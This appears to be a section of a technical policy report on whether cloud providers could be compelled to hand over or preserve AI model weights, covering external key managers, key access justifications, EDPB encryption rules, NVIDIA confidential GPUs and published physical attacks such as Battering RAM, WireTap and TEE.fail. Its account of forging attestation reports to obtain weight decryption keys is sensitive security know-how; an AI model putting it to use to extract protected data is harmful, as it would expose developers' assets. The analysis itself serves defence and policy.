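| REASON_UNSPECIFIED | Requests with no available reason, perhaps because of a bug | The developer has to guess whether the request is legitimate |

The first code covers the situation directly. The developer can set its key manager to refuse it, and Google can't change that policy. Refusal may also cause little disruption. Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* warns that a customer's service will become unavailable if it denies its own requests or those of Google's automated systems, but does not list problems from refusing legal requests. The same code also covers legal process from the customer, so a developer that blocks it might later have to unblock it for its own lawsuit.

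Valente, writing as a Google product manager in *Key Access Justifications*, claimed that under this arrangement Google has no way to decrypt stored data without the customer's approval, which the customer can withhold for any reason. Lance and Chuvakin (2021), in the Google white paper *Protecting data with Google Cloud External Key Manager*, argue that a demand for a customer's keys is "impossible" for the provider to meet because it doesn't have them. This is true of the external key, but a state that wants the weights doesn't need that key if Google can get the developer's key manager to decrypt the data keys.

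Whether Google could do that depends on whether the codes are accurate. Google's systems generate them, and the key manager can't independently check the stated reason. If Google labelled a request under a legal order as the customer's own access, a normal policy would approve it, because refusing that code would also block the developer's work. Valente says Google commits to protecting the integrity of the justifications, but the developer can't verify this the way it can verify a digital signature. Nothing in Google's documentation suggests that the company has ever mislabelled a request, but a legal order could conflict with that commitment.

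Even accurate codes have gaps. By definition, the warning about a reset account applies for only seven days, so a request on the eighth day could carry the ordinary customer code. Other codes are imprecise. A developer that follows Google's advice to allow CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING approves requests without knowing their exact reason, although Google's definition of that code does not include legal demands.

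The feature is also limited to Assured Workloads, a service for customers with special regulatory needs, and exempts some server and disk features, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. Only certain packages let an external key manager enforce the policy. In the others, Google's own key service enforces it, which gives the developer less protection against an order to Google. The justification codes apply only when stored data becomes data in use, so once a service has the data key, the developer can't refuse later uses of the data. Google's own logs don't help to block a request, because Google records the reason after the operation is complete.

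Google lets a "trusted sovereign partner" create and manage external keys for customers who don't run their own key manager. A state could then send an order to the partner, which might be easier to persuade than the developer and would have less reason to destroy a key. This could help with preservation, since a separate company would already hold the key.

### The European regulators' test

European privacy regulators have examined whether technical measures can stop a foreign government from obtaining data through the company that stores it. In *Schrems II*, the EU's top court ruled that companies sending personal data abroad must check whether foreign law undermines its protection. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, followed with Recommendations 01/2020, the final version of which works through a series of scenarios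 (EDPB, 2021). The recommendations concern personal data rather than model weights, but the technical question is nearly the same.

In the first scenario, a company uses a foreign hosting provider only for storage, such as backups. The EDPB considers encryption an effective protection here under six conditions. The company must encrypt the data before sending it, using encryption that the foreign authorities lack the resources to break. The encryption must remain strong for as long as the data needs to stay confidential, the software must implement it correctly, and the company must manage the keys reliably. Finally, control of the keys must rest solely with the company or with a body it trusts in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection.

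A developer that encrypts its checkpoints on its own premises and keeps the key there could meet this test. The usual use of AWS's external key store probably would not, even though the external key never leaves the developer's hardware. S3 receives the file in readable form and encrypts it on arrival, whereas the EDPB's first condition requires encryption before transmission. External keys therefore protect a checkpoint stored in S3 better than one the developer is saving or loading.

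Another scenario covers cloud services that need readable data to do their work. If the foreign authorities' powers go too far, the EDPB says it is "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" that would prevent their access. It adds that encrypting data in transit and at rest is not enough if the provider has the keys. Moving the root key elsewhere would not take a service out of this scenario, because the provider would still handle the plaintext. Training or running a model on ordinary rented GPUs fits this scenario. The EDPB did not rule out that later technology could let providers do the work without readable access.

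The EDPB also recognized that an order might extend to keys. It gives the example of US companies subject to section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, whose duty to turn over data in their "possession, custody or control" may include the keys needed to read it. This is one reason the EDPB wants the keys held elsewhere, and it is similar to Rogers's argument about keys in a provider's own service.

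The Asia Cloud Computing Association (2020) told the EDPB that some of the draft's encryption requirements were too complex to be workable and would raise costs and security risks. That objection may be fair for an ordinary business that wants to use a wide range of cloud services, but a provider with access to plaintext could still be made to disclose it, as the EDPB pointed out.

In a footnote, the EDPB asks companies to consider how long their encryption will last, because authorities might store encrypted data until they can decrypt it. A state could keep the unreadable 14 TB copy of the checkpoint in the hope of decrypting it later. The EDPB is mainly concerned with public-key encryption, however, and the 256-bit symmetric keys that protect the checkpoint would be much harder to break. By the time anyone could break them, the model would probably be obsolete.

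### Outages, delays and lost keys

AWS discourages most customers from using external keys. A product manager quoted in its launch announcement compared the arrangement to "running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path." AWS expects only a small percentage of customers to adopt external keys, and says that for most customers, the extra work and the risks to availability and performance will outweigh the "perceived security benefits".

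Every uncached request for a data key has to travel to the developer's equipment and back. AWS recommends a site close enough for a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less and warns that KMS cannot operate if delays are typically above 250 milliseconds. The developer could not then start servers or store and retrieve S3 files that depend on the external key. Google similarly warns in *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* that reads and writes may fail if the external service is unavailable.

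These risks would be considerable for a large training run. At MLCommons's rate of 155 checkpoints a day for a cluster of 16,000 chips, the developer would need about 159,000 new data keys a day, requested in bursts of 1,024. Bucket keys could greatly reduce the number of requests, but withdrawing the external key would then be slightly slower to take full effect.

A key manager outage would do the most damage if part of the cluster failed during it, because the developer could not reload its last checkpoint from S3 and 16,000 chips might sit idle until the key manager came back. Meta's figures for a cluster of that size work out to about one failure every three hours, so a one-hour outage would have roughly a one in four chance of overlapping with a new failure.

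Permanent loss is worse, because neither AWS nor Google can recover the data if the developer loses the external key and has no backup. The developer has to provide the duplicate hardware, backups and security that AWS would otherwise supply. AWS expects this to raise the developer's costs substantially, even though the fee for the key stays at $1 a month. A long suspension could make accidental loss more likely, since a developer with no income might neglect the equipment or dismiss the people who know how to run it. An order that relied on the developer's key to preserve the weights would need to ensure that someone kept paying to maintain the key.

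AWS suggests that some customers could instead import a key into KMS and set it to expire very soon, which it says might give similar control without the same risks to availability. The two options are less alike if the provider is ordered to hand over the weights, because AWS can use an imported key until it expires without sending any request to the developer's equipment.

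## Confidential GPUs: NVIDIA's protected modes from Hopper to Rubin

An external key stops protecting a checkpoint once the developer loads the decrypted weights into memory. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* calls this a "critical exposure window", and NVIDIA designed its confidential GPUs to close it. Some Intel and AMD processors could already shield a virtual machine from the host, but that protection did not extend to GPUs, where most AI computation runs. The H100, part of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the first GPU with comprehensive protection. NVIDIA added the software for it in July 2023, according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a guide from the confidential-computing software vendor Edgeless Systems. The later Blackwell and Rubin generations also have this protection.

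### A protected session, step by step

A protected session needs a GPU and a processor that both support confidential computing. The processor runs a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory so that the host can't read it. NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), sets out the main stages of a session. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* adds many details from experiments that Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) ran at IBM and Ohio State University. When a developer wants to load a checkpoint, the session runs as follows.

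1. The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it, which clears anything the previous customer left in its memory.
2. The GPU checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware and records a measurement, or short fingerprint, of what it loads. Engineers call this a measured boot. The GPU then closes off most of its memory and controls to the rest of the server.
3. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine containing the developer's software. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that exists only for that machine.
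4. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware.
5. The GPU and the processor each produce a signed attestation report.
6. The developer's key service compares the reports with the values it expects. If they match, it sends the checkpoint's key to the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the session key and passes them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them and computes on plaintext.
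8. At the end of the session, the hardware clears the GPU and destroys the temporary keys.

The driver and the GPU agree on the session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a line that others can read. In its classic form, *g* and *p* are public numbers. The driver picks a secret *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*, while the GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. Each side raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret, modulo *p*, so both get *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod *p*. The host can see both messages but cannot feasibly compute the shared secret from them.

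The host could still try to intercept the exchange by running a separate one with each side. Edgeless Systems explains that the GPU signs its part of the exchange together with the firmware measurement, which exposes the interception. Each H100 has its own private key, burned into the chip at the factory, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key.

### The check before the key

The key service's check in step 6 stops the provider from running an imitation enclave. NVIDIA offers programmers a debugging mode that leaves encryption on but reopens performance counters that could reveal something about the work. If the provider starts the GPU in this mode, it is identified as such and fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025). If the provider alters the software in the virtual machine, the processor's measurement changes. The check also catches outdated firmware.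 Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's signature shows only that firmware is authentic, and that signed firmware may still be flawed or revoked.

This protects the developer against the provider only if the provider doesn't control the check. If the developer leaves both the check and the key in the provider's key service, the provider presumably decides what counts as passing, as it does with key policies. The developer also has to encrypt its checkpoints inside the enclave before storing them, because otherwise S3 would receive them in readable form.

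Attestation is usually a one-time event at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Once the enclave has the key, the developer can't take it back by switching off its key service. The developer has to shut down the enclave or build in a requirement that it check in again. An order requiring the developer to withdraw its keys would block new enclaves but would not stop those already running.

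### What is encrypted, and what relies on packaging

The weights change form several times on their way from the disk to the GPU.

| Where the weights are | Form | What keeps the provider out |
|---|---|---|
| On disk | Encrypted | The developer's key |
| In the virtual machine's memory | Encrypted in the memory chips, plaintext inside the processor | The processor's encryption and access checks |
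| Between the processor and the GPU | Encrypted | The session key |
| In an H100's memory | Plaintext | The GPU's access controls and physical packaging |
| Between GPUs | Plaintext on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | On Hopper, access controls and the difficulty of tapping the wiring |

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the virtual machine puts the encrypted weights in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the GPU and the host can read. The host can copy the buffer, but it gets only ciphertext. It can't usefully alter the contents either, because each message carries a tag that reveals changes. Both ends also count the messages, so the GPU rejects any old message the host resends.

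The weights are not encrypted inside an H100. The GPU can set aside around 90 percent of its memory as a protected region, and its circuits block outside access to that region. The memory chips sit in the same sealed package as the processor, so reading them directly would mean opening the package and probing the connections inside. Gu and colleagues explain that the threat model excludes this attack as highly impractical. On the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU whose memory is outside the package, NVIDIA encrypts the data passing between the GPU and its memory.

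In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur claim protection against "basic physical attacks", such as a device that records traffic on the server's wiring. A cloud provider houses the servers, so it has more opportunity than most attackers to try harder physical attacks. Researchers have tested the limits of such protection with attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The small management computer that lets technicians control a server remotely could also give a provider's staff a way around the operating system, but according to the white paper, a GPU in confidential mode gives that computer only basic information about the card's health.

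If everything works as designed, the provider never has the weights in a form it can read, so it can't hand them over. But outsiders can't fully verify the design. Gu and colleagues modified NVIDIA's kernel module, the only open-source part of the system, to observe what it did. They reported security weaknesses to NVIDIA but had to speculate about the parts they couldn't test. They couldn't determine which of the GPU's internal processors generates the attestation report, because NVIDIA's patents name one and a presentation suggests another. They found that the choice of processor made no difference to users, but their uncertainty shows how much a developer has to take on trust from NVIDIA.

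### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the protection has to cover groups of GPUs and the connections between them. NVIDIA's fastest connection is NVLink, which joins the GPUs in a server or rack. Confidential computing support for NVLink has changed more between generations than any other part of the system.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Plaintext inside the package | Encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, unclear for the B200 and B300 | Protected, by a method NVIDIA's product page does not specify |
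| NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs in one server | 8 GPUs in one server | 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack |

On Hopper, full confidential mode covers one GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA added a Protected PCIe mode that gives all eight GPUs in a server to a single virtual machine, but it encrypts only the traffic between the processor and the GPUs. Data sent between GPUs over NVLink stays in plaintext. Someone who tapped those links could presumably collect parts of the model or its intermediate results without opening a GPU.

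Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but software support came later. In August 2025 NVIDIA still supported only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* could not get NVLink working across eight GPUs, but later confirmed that B200 systems worked with a newer driver. NVIDIA now lists both the B200 and B300 as supporting groups of up to eight GPUs.

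Blackwell can also encrypt data directly on the link to the processor, without a bounce buffer. The processor, firmware, drivers and any switches between the GPU and the processor must all support this. A provider could therefore have Blackwell GPUs and still need the slower bounce buffer.

Rubin extends the protected group from a server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72's 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them as a single security domain. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts "every bus", or every data path between components. It is unclear from that description whether the weights are also encrypted while in GPU memory.

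MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* quotes Ian Buck of NVIDIA as saying that Amazon and Google Cloud were running Rubin systems in production and that NVIDIA was making more than 1,000 racks a month. The hardware can be used without its confidential mode, and Buck's remarks did not address whether either company had turned it on.

### How much the protection slows a model

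Encryption does little to slow calculations inside the GPU, because the GPU works on plaintext in either mode. Most of the delay comes from moving data in and out and from the extra work of sending each instruction securely. Workloads that do more calculation for each piece of data the GPU receives should therefore slow down less.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested this on single H100 and H200 GPUs. They compared the speed of three language models, with 8 billion, 14 billion and 70 billion parameters, with protection on and off. Protection reduced speed by less than 9 percent on average. The smallest model slowed most, while the largest, which they compressed to fit on one GPU, slowed very little on the H100. Losses were greater on the newer H200. Some of the researchers work at Phala Network and io.net, which have a commercial interest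 in this kind of computing, but NVIDIA did not run the tests.

NVIDIA's July 2026 benchmark used a much larger model, Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server. Across the 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests that NVIDIA reports, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with an average of just under 4 percent. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached 98 percent. NVIDIA also says it measured how long users wait for the first word of an answer, but it left this out of its table of results. Zhu and colleagues found that the wait for the first word worsened more than the speed of the words that followed.

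A weaker source reports a far worse result. *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, an AI-written article from gentic.news, relays a claim by the cloud company Verda that confidential mode made the same Qwen model 61 percent slower on Blackwell GPUs. The article attributes the loss to the absence of NVLink multicast, which lets one GPU send the same data to several others at once.

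| Test | Hardware | Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200 | Inference, 8 to 70 billion parameters | Under 9% on average |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Inference, 397 billion parameters | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Verda, as relayed by gentic.news | Blackwell GPUs | Inference, 397 billion parameters | 61%, unconfirmed |

The two Blackwell results might both be right. NVIDIA ran its unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, an option for faster communication between GPUs. If that option depends on multicast, leaving it out would have slowed the baseline and made the slowdown from protection look smaller. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, so a similar limit on Blackwell is plausible. But the article gives no visible support for its further claim that the problem is permanent, and later software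 might fix it.

For Rubin, NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" across the whole rack, but gives no separate figures for it.

### Training at the frontier

All three tests measured inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. During inference, the weights enter GPU memory once and stay there, while fairly small amounts of text go in and out. Training is much more demanding because thousands of GPUs, most of them in different servers, have to exchange updates at every step.

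NVIDIA lists confidential training among the uses of a protected H100, with examples from fields that handle sensitive data, such as health care and financial services. A company could train a modest model on one GPU or one eight-GPU server, but Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs.

Servers usually exchange training data through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the processor. In 2025 NVIDIA listed this feature as incompatible with confidential mode on both Hopper and Blackwell, and did not include it among the features it might enable in a future release. Without it, the data must pass through the virtual machine, which decrypts them and re-encrypts them for the network. In confidential mode, early H100 systems could move only about 4 gigabytes a second between processor and GPU, a third of what even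 a 100-gigabit network link can carry.

A developer could probably still connect many enclaves over encrypted network links, since nothing in the design prevents it. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs would need 2,000 eight-GPU enclaves, and linking them this way might slow it severely. Runs that last weeks face another problem, because Hopper's eight-GPU mode can't change its encryption keys during a session. NVIDIA warns that the program will crash if it uses up the counter values that keep each encrypted message unique. Developers can avoid this by saving a checkpoint and restarting the virtual machine.

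Rubin reduces the number of enclaves in the same cluster to 223, one per rack. At the rate Buck gave, that many racks would take about a week to produce. But updates would still have to travel between racks, outside the single security domain NVIDIA describes.

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated frontier-scale training in confidential mode. NVIDIA says its newest products will help "frontier model builders", but its customer examples, such as Dell and SpaceXAI protecting model weights on companies' own premises, involve running finished models. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which will use confidential GPUs in Google Cloud, is a large deployment, but NVIDIA describes it as a service for answering users' requests.

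A developer that trains on rented GPUs in ordinary mode could therefore have strong protection for a finished model but much weaker protection for the same model during training.

### Dedicated hosts for AI labs

Confidential virtual machines assume that the provider runs the host. NVIDIA also describes an arrangement for AI labs, called confidential bare metal, in which the developer rents whole physical servers and runs all the software on them, including the host software. The company that owns the servers stays outside the trust boundary, meaning that the security of the running system should not depend on the owner's honesty.

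The developer's host software and administrators remain inside that boundary. On a dedicated host, the administrators are the developer's employees and are trusted, whereas a confidential virtual machine would protect the weights even from them. Trusting them is reasonable for a lab that worries mainly about its provider. But a state that wanted the weights would naturally direct its demand at the developer's staff, and a single cooperative administrator might be enough.

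On a shared host, the provider can stop the work by ending one virtual machine and leaving the others running. It has no host software on a dedicated server, so it would have to disconnect the network, reset the machine or turn off the power. It could then start the server with its own software, but the reset would clear the GPU's memory, and the developer's key service would not release a key to unfamiliar software.

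This arrangement is new, and providers are still adding it. In October 2026, CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs for AI work, announced that it intends to offer confidential computing on eight-GPU Rubin servers, starting with "select bare metal environments". The servers were due in the last quarter of that year. The plan combines the enclaves with keys that customers hold in their own systems or another company's cloud, and customers could require attestation before any key is released. CoreWeave also encrypts traffic across its backbone network, but it runs that encryption itself, so the developer would need its own layer of encryption to stop CoreWeave from reading the traffic.

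### Google's TPUs and AWS's Trainium

NVIDIA's protections do not cover Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) or AWS's Trainium, the AI chips the two companies design for their own clouds. Trainium servers run on AWS's Nitro system, which moves networking, storage and management off the main processor and onto separate AWS hardware. AWS's claims about shutting out its own operators should therefore apply to Trainium servers. AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, which isolate sensitive work on a server's processor and can use attestation to obtain keys, but weights in a Trainium chip's memory are outside the enclave.

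NVIDIA, a separate company from the cloud provider, vouches for the GPUs in the provider's data centre. But AWS designs both the Trainium chip and the Nitro system, writes the firmware and owns the data centre, so a developer using Trainium has no outside manufacturer to rely on if AWS decides to obey an order. AWS could presumably sign altered firmware for its own servers. If installing it required a restart, AWS would lose the weights in memory and have to wait for the developer to reload them.

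Google likewise makes the TPUs it offers to cloud customers. Its Private AI Compute service, announced in 2025, runs Google's Gemini models on TPUs in an environment meant to keep users' data from Google's staff. This suggests Google can build meaningful protection around TPUs, but protecting users' data in a service Google operates is a different problem from hiding an outside developer's weights from Google.

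In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 argues that a model is only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre it runs on. If a developer runs the same model on confidential NVIDIA GPUs with one provider and on less protected chips with another, a state that wants the weights can order the second provider to hand them over.

### Stopping an enclave

Confidential computing protects a workload's secrecy and integrity, so outsiders can neither read it nor alter it unnoticed. It does not protect availability, the assurance that the workload will keep running. Gu and colleagues explain that the host controls the computing resources and can always withhold them. Nertney and Mandakolathur concede that a provider can cut the power or the customer's network access, and that such attacks "cannot have software blocks".

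The provider can therefore stop a model it can't read, although the method it chooses affects what remains in memory.

| What the provider does | Effect on the work | Effect on data in the enclave's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends the developer's account | Blocks new rentals, but a running enclave may continue | None |
| Blocks the network | Cuts off users, and stalls training that spans several servers | None while the machines stay on |
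| Stops scheduling the virtual machine | Halts the work | Probably none at first, though the work may not resume cleanly |
| Ends the virtual machine or resets the GPU | Ends the work | Permanent loss |
| Cuts the power | Ends the work | Permanent loss |

Enclaves make it harder to stop one model while leaving another running. Heim and colleagues thought a provider would have to look at a customer's code or data to do this, which enclaves prevent. The provider can still measure a server's electricity use, which would suggest whether the GPUs were busy, but not which model they were running. If the developer runs several models in one enclave, the provider has to stop them all to stop one.

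NVIDIA might also be able to help with a stop. It runs an online service that reports whether a GPU's certificate is still valid for confidential computing. If a state persuaded NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of a developer's GPUs, new enclaves on them would fail any check that used this service. Running enclaves would be unaffected until their next check. The developer could also ignore the revocation, because verification can take place offline, according to Edgeless Systems.

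### What survives a sudden stop

A provider can't preserve a model by copying an enclave's memory before turning off the machine. The host can copy only the encrypted memory of the virtual machine, and it can't reach the protected region of the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the temporary keys are stored where the host can't access them, and the hardware destroys them when the virtual machine ends or the GPU resets.

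Encrypted checkpoints survive because they are stored outside the enclave and use longer-lasting keys. Suppose a developer is training a trillion-parameter model on 16,000 GPUs inside enclaves, and the provider cuts the power at 10:31. In line with the figures from MLCommons and Lockwood, the developer has been saving a checkpoint to its servers' drives every nine minutes and to shared storage every 40 minutes.

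| Part of the run | Where it was | After the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from 10:00 | Shared storage | Readable with the developer's key |
| Checkpoint from 10:27 | Drives inside the servers | Readable only if both the drives and their keys survive |
| Progress since 10:27 | Memory | Lost |

If only the shared copy survives, the developer loses 31 minutes of work by 16,000 GPUs, or about 8,300 GPU-hours, which is tolerable for a run lasting weeks. The checkpoint from 10:27 is at risk because a confidential virtual machine normally encrypts its drives itself. If the machine created the drive key at startup and never stored a copy elsewhere, the key disappears with the machine, and no one can read the drives even if the provider preserves them all perfectly.

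A sudden stop does less damage when a finished model is answering requests, because its weights were loaded from a stored file. The enclave loses the conversations in progress and any logs it has not yet written out. If the suspension followed an incident, an investigator might want those records, and neither the provider nor the developer could recover them.

A provider could reduce the loss by cutting off the network first and leaving the power on. The data would stay in memory while the machines were running, and the developer could later agree to have the enclaves write a final encrypted checkpoint. The provider would have to keep thousands of idle GPUs powered in the meantime. It would also be relying on software it can't inspect, and the developer could have programmed that software to erase the weights as soon as it lost contact.

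## Physical attacks on secure hardware: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

A provider that can't read an enclave through software still owns the server and has physical access to it. In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three attacks that require such access: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The attacks used cheap homemade equipment to defeat the memory protection in Intel and AMD server processors. They matter for confidential GPUs because a protected virtual machine on such a processor handles the weights before the GPU receives them.

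The "TEE" in TEE.fail stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave. Intel has two kinds. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a program, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) also protects virtual machines, and its current version is SEV-SNP.

### What the attacks needed and what they obtained

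All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper proposing a defence, traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. If *k* is the encryption key and *a* the address where the processor stores some data, the memory module receives

Encrypt(*k*, *a*, data).

While the key stays the same, identical data at the same address produce identical ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic can see when a value recurs, and can sometimes identify it if there are few possibilities. SGX on consumer PCs avoided this by changing an input to the encryption on every write. *TEE.fail* says the server version dropped that protection as part of an effort to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

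| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Georgia Tech and Purdue |
| Processors | Intel with SGX, AMD with SEV | Intel with SGX | Intel with SGX and TDX, AMD with SEV-SNP |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | More than Battering RAM | Under $1,000 |
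| What the interposer does | Redirects memory accesses | Records encrypted traffic | Records encrypted traffic |
| What the researchers obtained | Access to read and change protected memory | Keys that sign attestation reports | Keys that sign Intel attestation reports, and other secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves |

Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which gives the attacker access to protected data. After the same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, Intel and AMD responded with checks that run when a server starts. Battering RAM evades them because the interposer behaves normally during startup and starts redirecting addresses only later.

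WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts, which works only for data with few possible values. This makes it a poor way to read weights, because the processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and a block of eight 2-byte weights has far too many possible values to list. The TEE.fail equipment also observed just one memory channel, on Intel servers that need at least 16 channels to run an enclave. Observing traffic works much better against a secret key that a program uses in a predictable way, and the provider may need only a key to obtain the weights.

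Battering RAM's access to protected memory could in principle expose the weights themselves while they are loaded there, but neither group appears to have extracted a model.

An attacker has to install the interposer before the workload starts. Installation requires removing a memory module, and ordinary server memory loses its contents when the power is off. A provider that receives an order while the developer's model is running would therefore erase the weights from memory if it shut down the server to install the device. It would instead have to prepare a server in advance and wait for the developer to use it, or obtain an attestation key from a different machine.

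A provider is much better placed than an outside hacker to carry out these attacks. Chuang and colleagues had to modify the server's operating system as well as attach their equipment, and on a shared host the provider already controls that software. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to physical access, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

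### A forged attestation report

A stolen attestation key is more useful to a provider than any single secret in memory, because a developer's key service releases the weights' decryption key based on attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's signing credentials from a machine that attestation rated fully up to date. They could then sign reports for software running with no protection. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack lets a hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while looking at the user's data.

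Suppose a developer stores an encrypted trillion-parameter model with a provider, and the developer's key service automatically releases the decryption key to any enclave that passes attestation. The developer then rents another server to handle more users. If the provider has a stolen attestation key, it could supply an ordinary server and forge the attestation report.

| | Genuine enclave | Forged report |
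|---|---|---|
| Who signs the report | The protected hardware | The provider, using the stolen key |
| What the developer's key service finds | The signature and software measurements are correct | The signature and software measurements are correct |
| Where the released key goes | Memory the provider can't read | Memory the provider can read |
| What the provider can do with the stored weights | Copy 2 TB of ciphertext | Decrypt and copy all 2 TB |

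The developer might not notice anything, because it asked for a new server and received a key request that looked normal. The provider does not have to break the encryption on the stored files or install anything in the servers already running the model.

Forging an attestation report greatly reduces the problem of scale, because the provider needs a key from only one machine, which could be in its own laboratory. Chuang and colleagues say their leaked key could sign false reports for any processor. Without forgery, the provider would have to attack every server, and a cluster of 16,000 GPUs has about 2,000 eight-GPU servers. Equipping each for less than $1,000 would cost under $2 million, which is small compared with the price of the GPUs, but technicians would have to take every server out of service and adapt a laboratory attack to work reliably on all of them.

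They also showed how a single failure can expose a secret that many machines share. Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of about $57 million, stored the same master key in an enclave on every computer that validated its transactions. The researchers extracted a private key from one computer's enclave and used it, rather than a stolen attestation key, to obtain the master key, which exposed data across the network. A developer that gives every enclave the same key to its weights takes a similar risk.

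The developer can reduce the damage by encrypting different parts of a checkpoint with different keys. If its 14 TB checkpoint consists of 1,024 files, each with its own data key, the key service could give each enclave only the keys to the files it needs. A provider that used a forged report to obtain one data key could then decrypt only about 14 GB, and it would have to get forged reports accepted many more times to collect the rest. This suits training, where each server may need only part of a checkpoint, but it helps less when a server has to load the complete model to answer requests.

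A forged report also works only while the key service still responds to requests, so a provider that suspended the developer's accounts first could again be left with ciphertext. The provider would need to have stolen an attestation key before the order arrived, or have enough time to extract one while the developer kept working.

The technical knowledge is now easier to obtain. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team published everything needed to build its interposer. Chuang and colleagues say earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, which is one reason companies dismissed these attacks as impractical outside a laboratory. A provider would still need specialist staff to work secretly against its own customer, and no provider is publicly known to have done this, under an order or otherwise.

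### How far the attacks reached NVIDIA's GPUs

Neither group broke the protection inside an NVIDIA GPU. Chuang and colleagues attacked the processor's half of the attestation, using dstack, a Phala Network toolkit for running programs in TDX virtual machines. By presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, they passed the GPU check while running two applications without protection. One was a notebook for writing and running code, and the other was a chat interface for a language model.

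The GPU's report was genuine, but it described a GPU somewhere else. The developer normally relies on the protected virtual machine to correctly identify the GPU it is using. Once the researchers could forge the processor's report, they could also lie about which GPU was in use.

A session already running on genuine hardware is safer, because these attacks did not extract an H100's own signing key or read its memory. But a provider that forges the attestation report before the session starts can obtain the decryption key and decrypt the weights without sending them to a GPU. NVIDIA says confidential computing shuts out anyone with physical access to the server. That holds only if the processor also withstands physical attacks, which Intel and AMD do not promise.

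NVIDIA's largest Rubin systems might resist this better. They use NVIDIA's own processors, which neither group tested, and NVIDIA describes all the processors and GPUs in a rack as one security domain. If attestation proves that a GPU and a processor belong to the same rack, a report borrowed from another machine should fail. This advantage is plausible, but outsiders have not yet tested it.

Traffic between Hopper GPUs is unencrypted, which is a separate physical weakness. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attacker could expose this traffic, but equipment able to decode it may be hard to obtain because NVIDIA's link technology is proprietary. This difficulty would hinder an ordinary thief more than a state that could also order NVIDIA to help.

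### What the chip makers exclude

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against that person altering data or replaying old data. Because it had published these limits in 2021, Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM.

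Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) extends the warning to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 series but leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation because it considers physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

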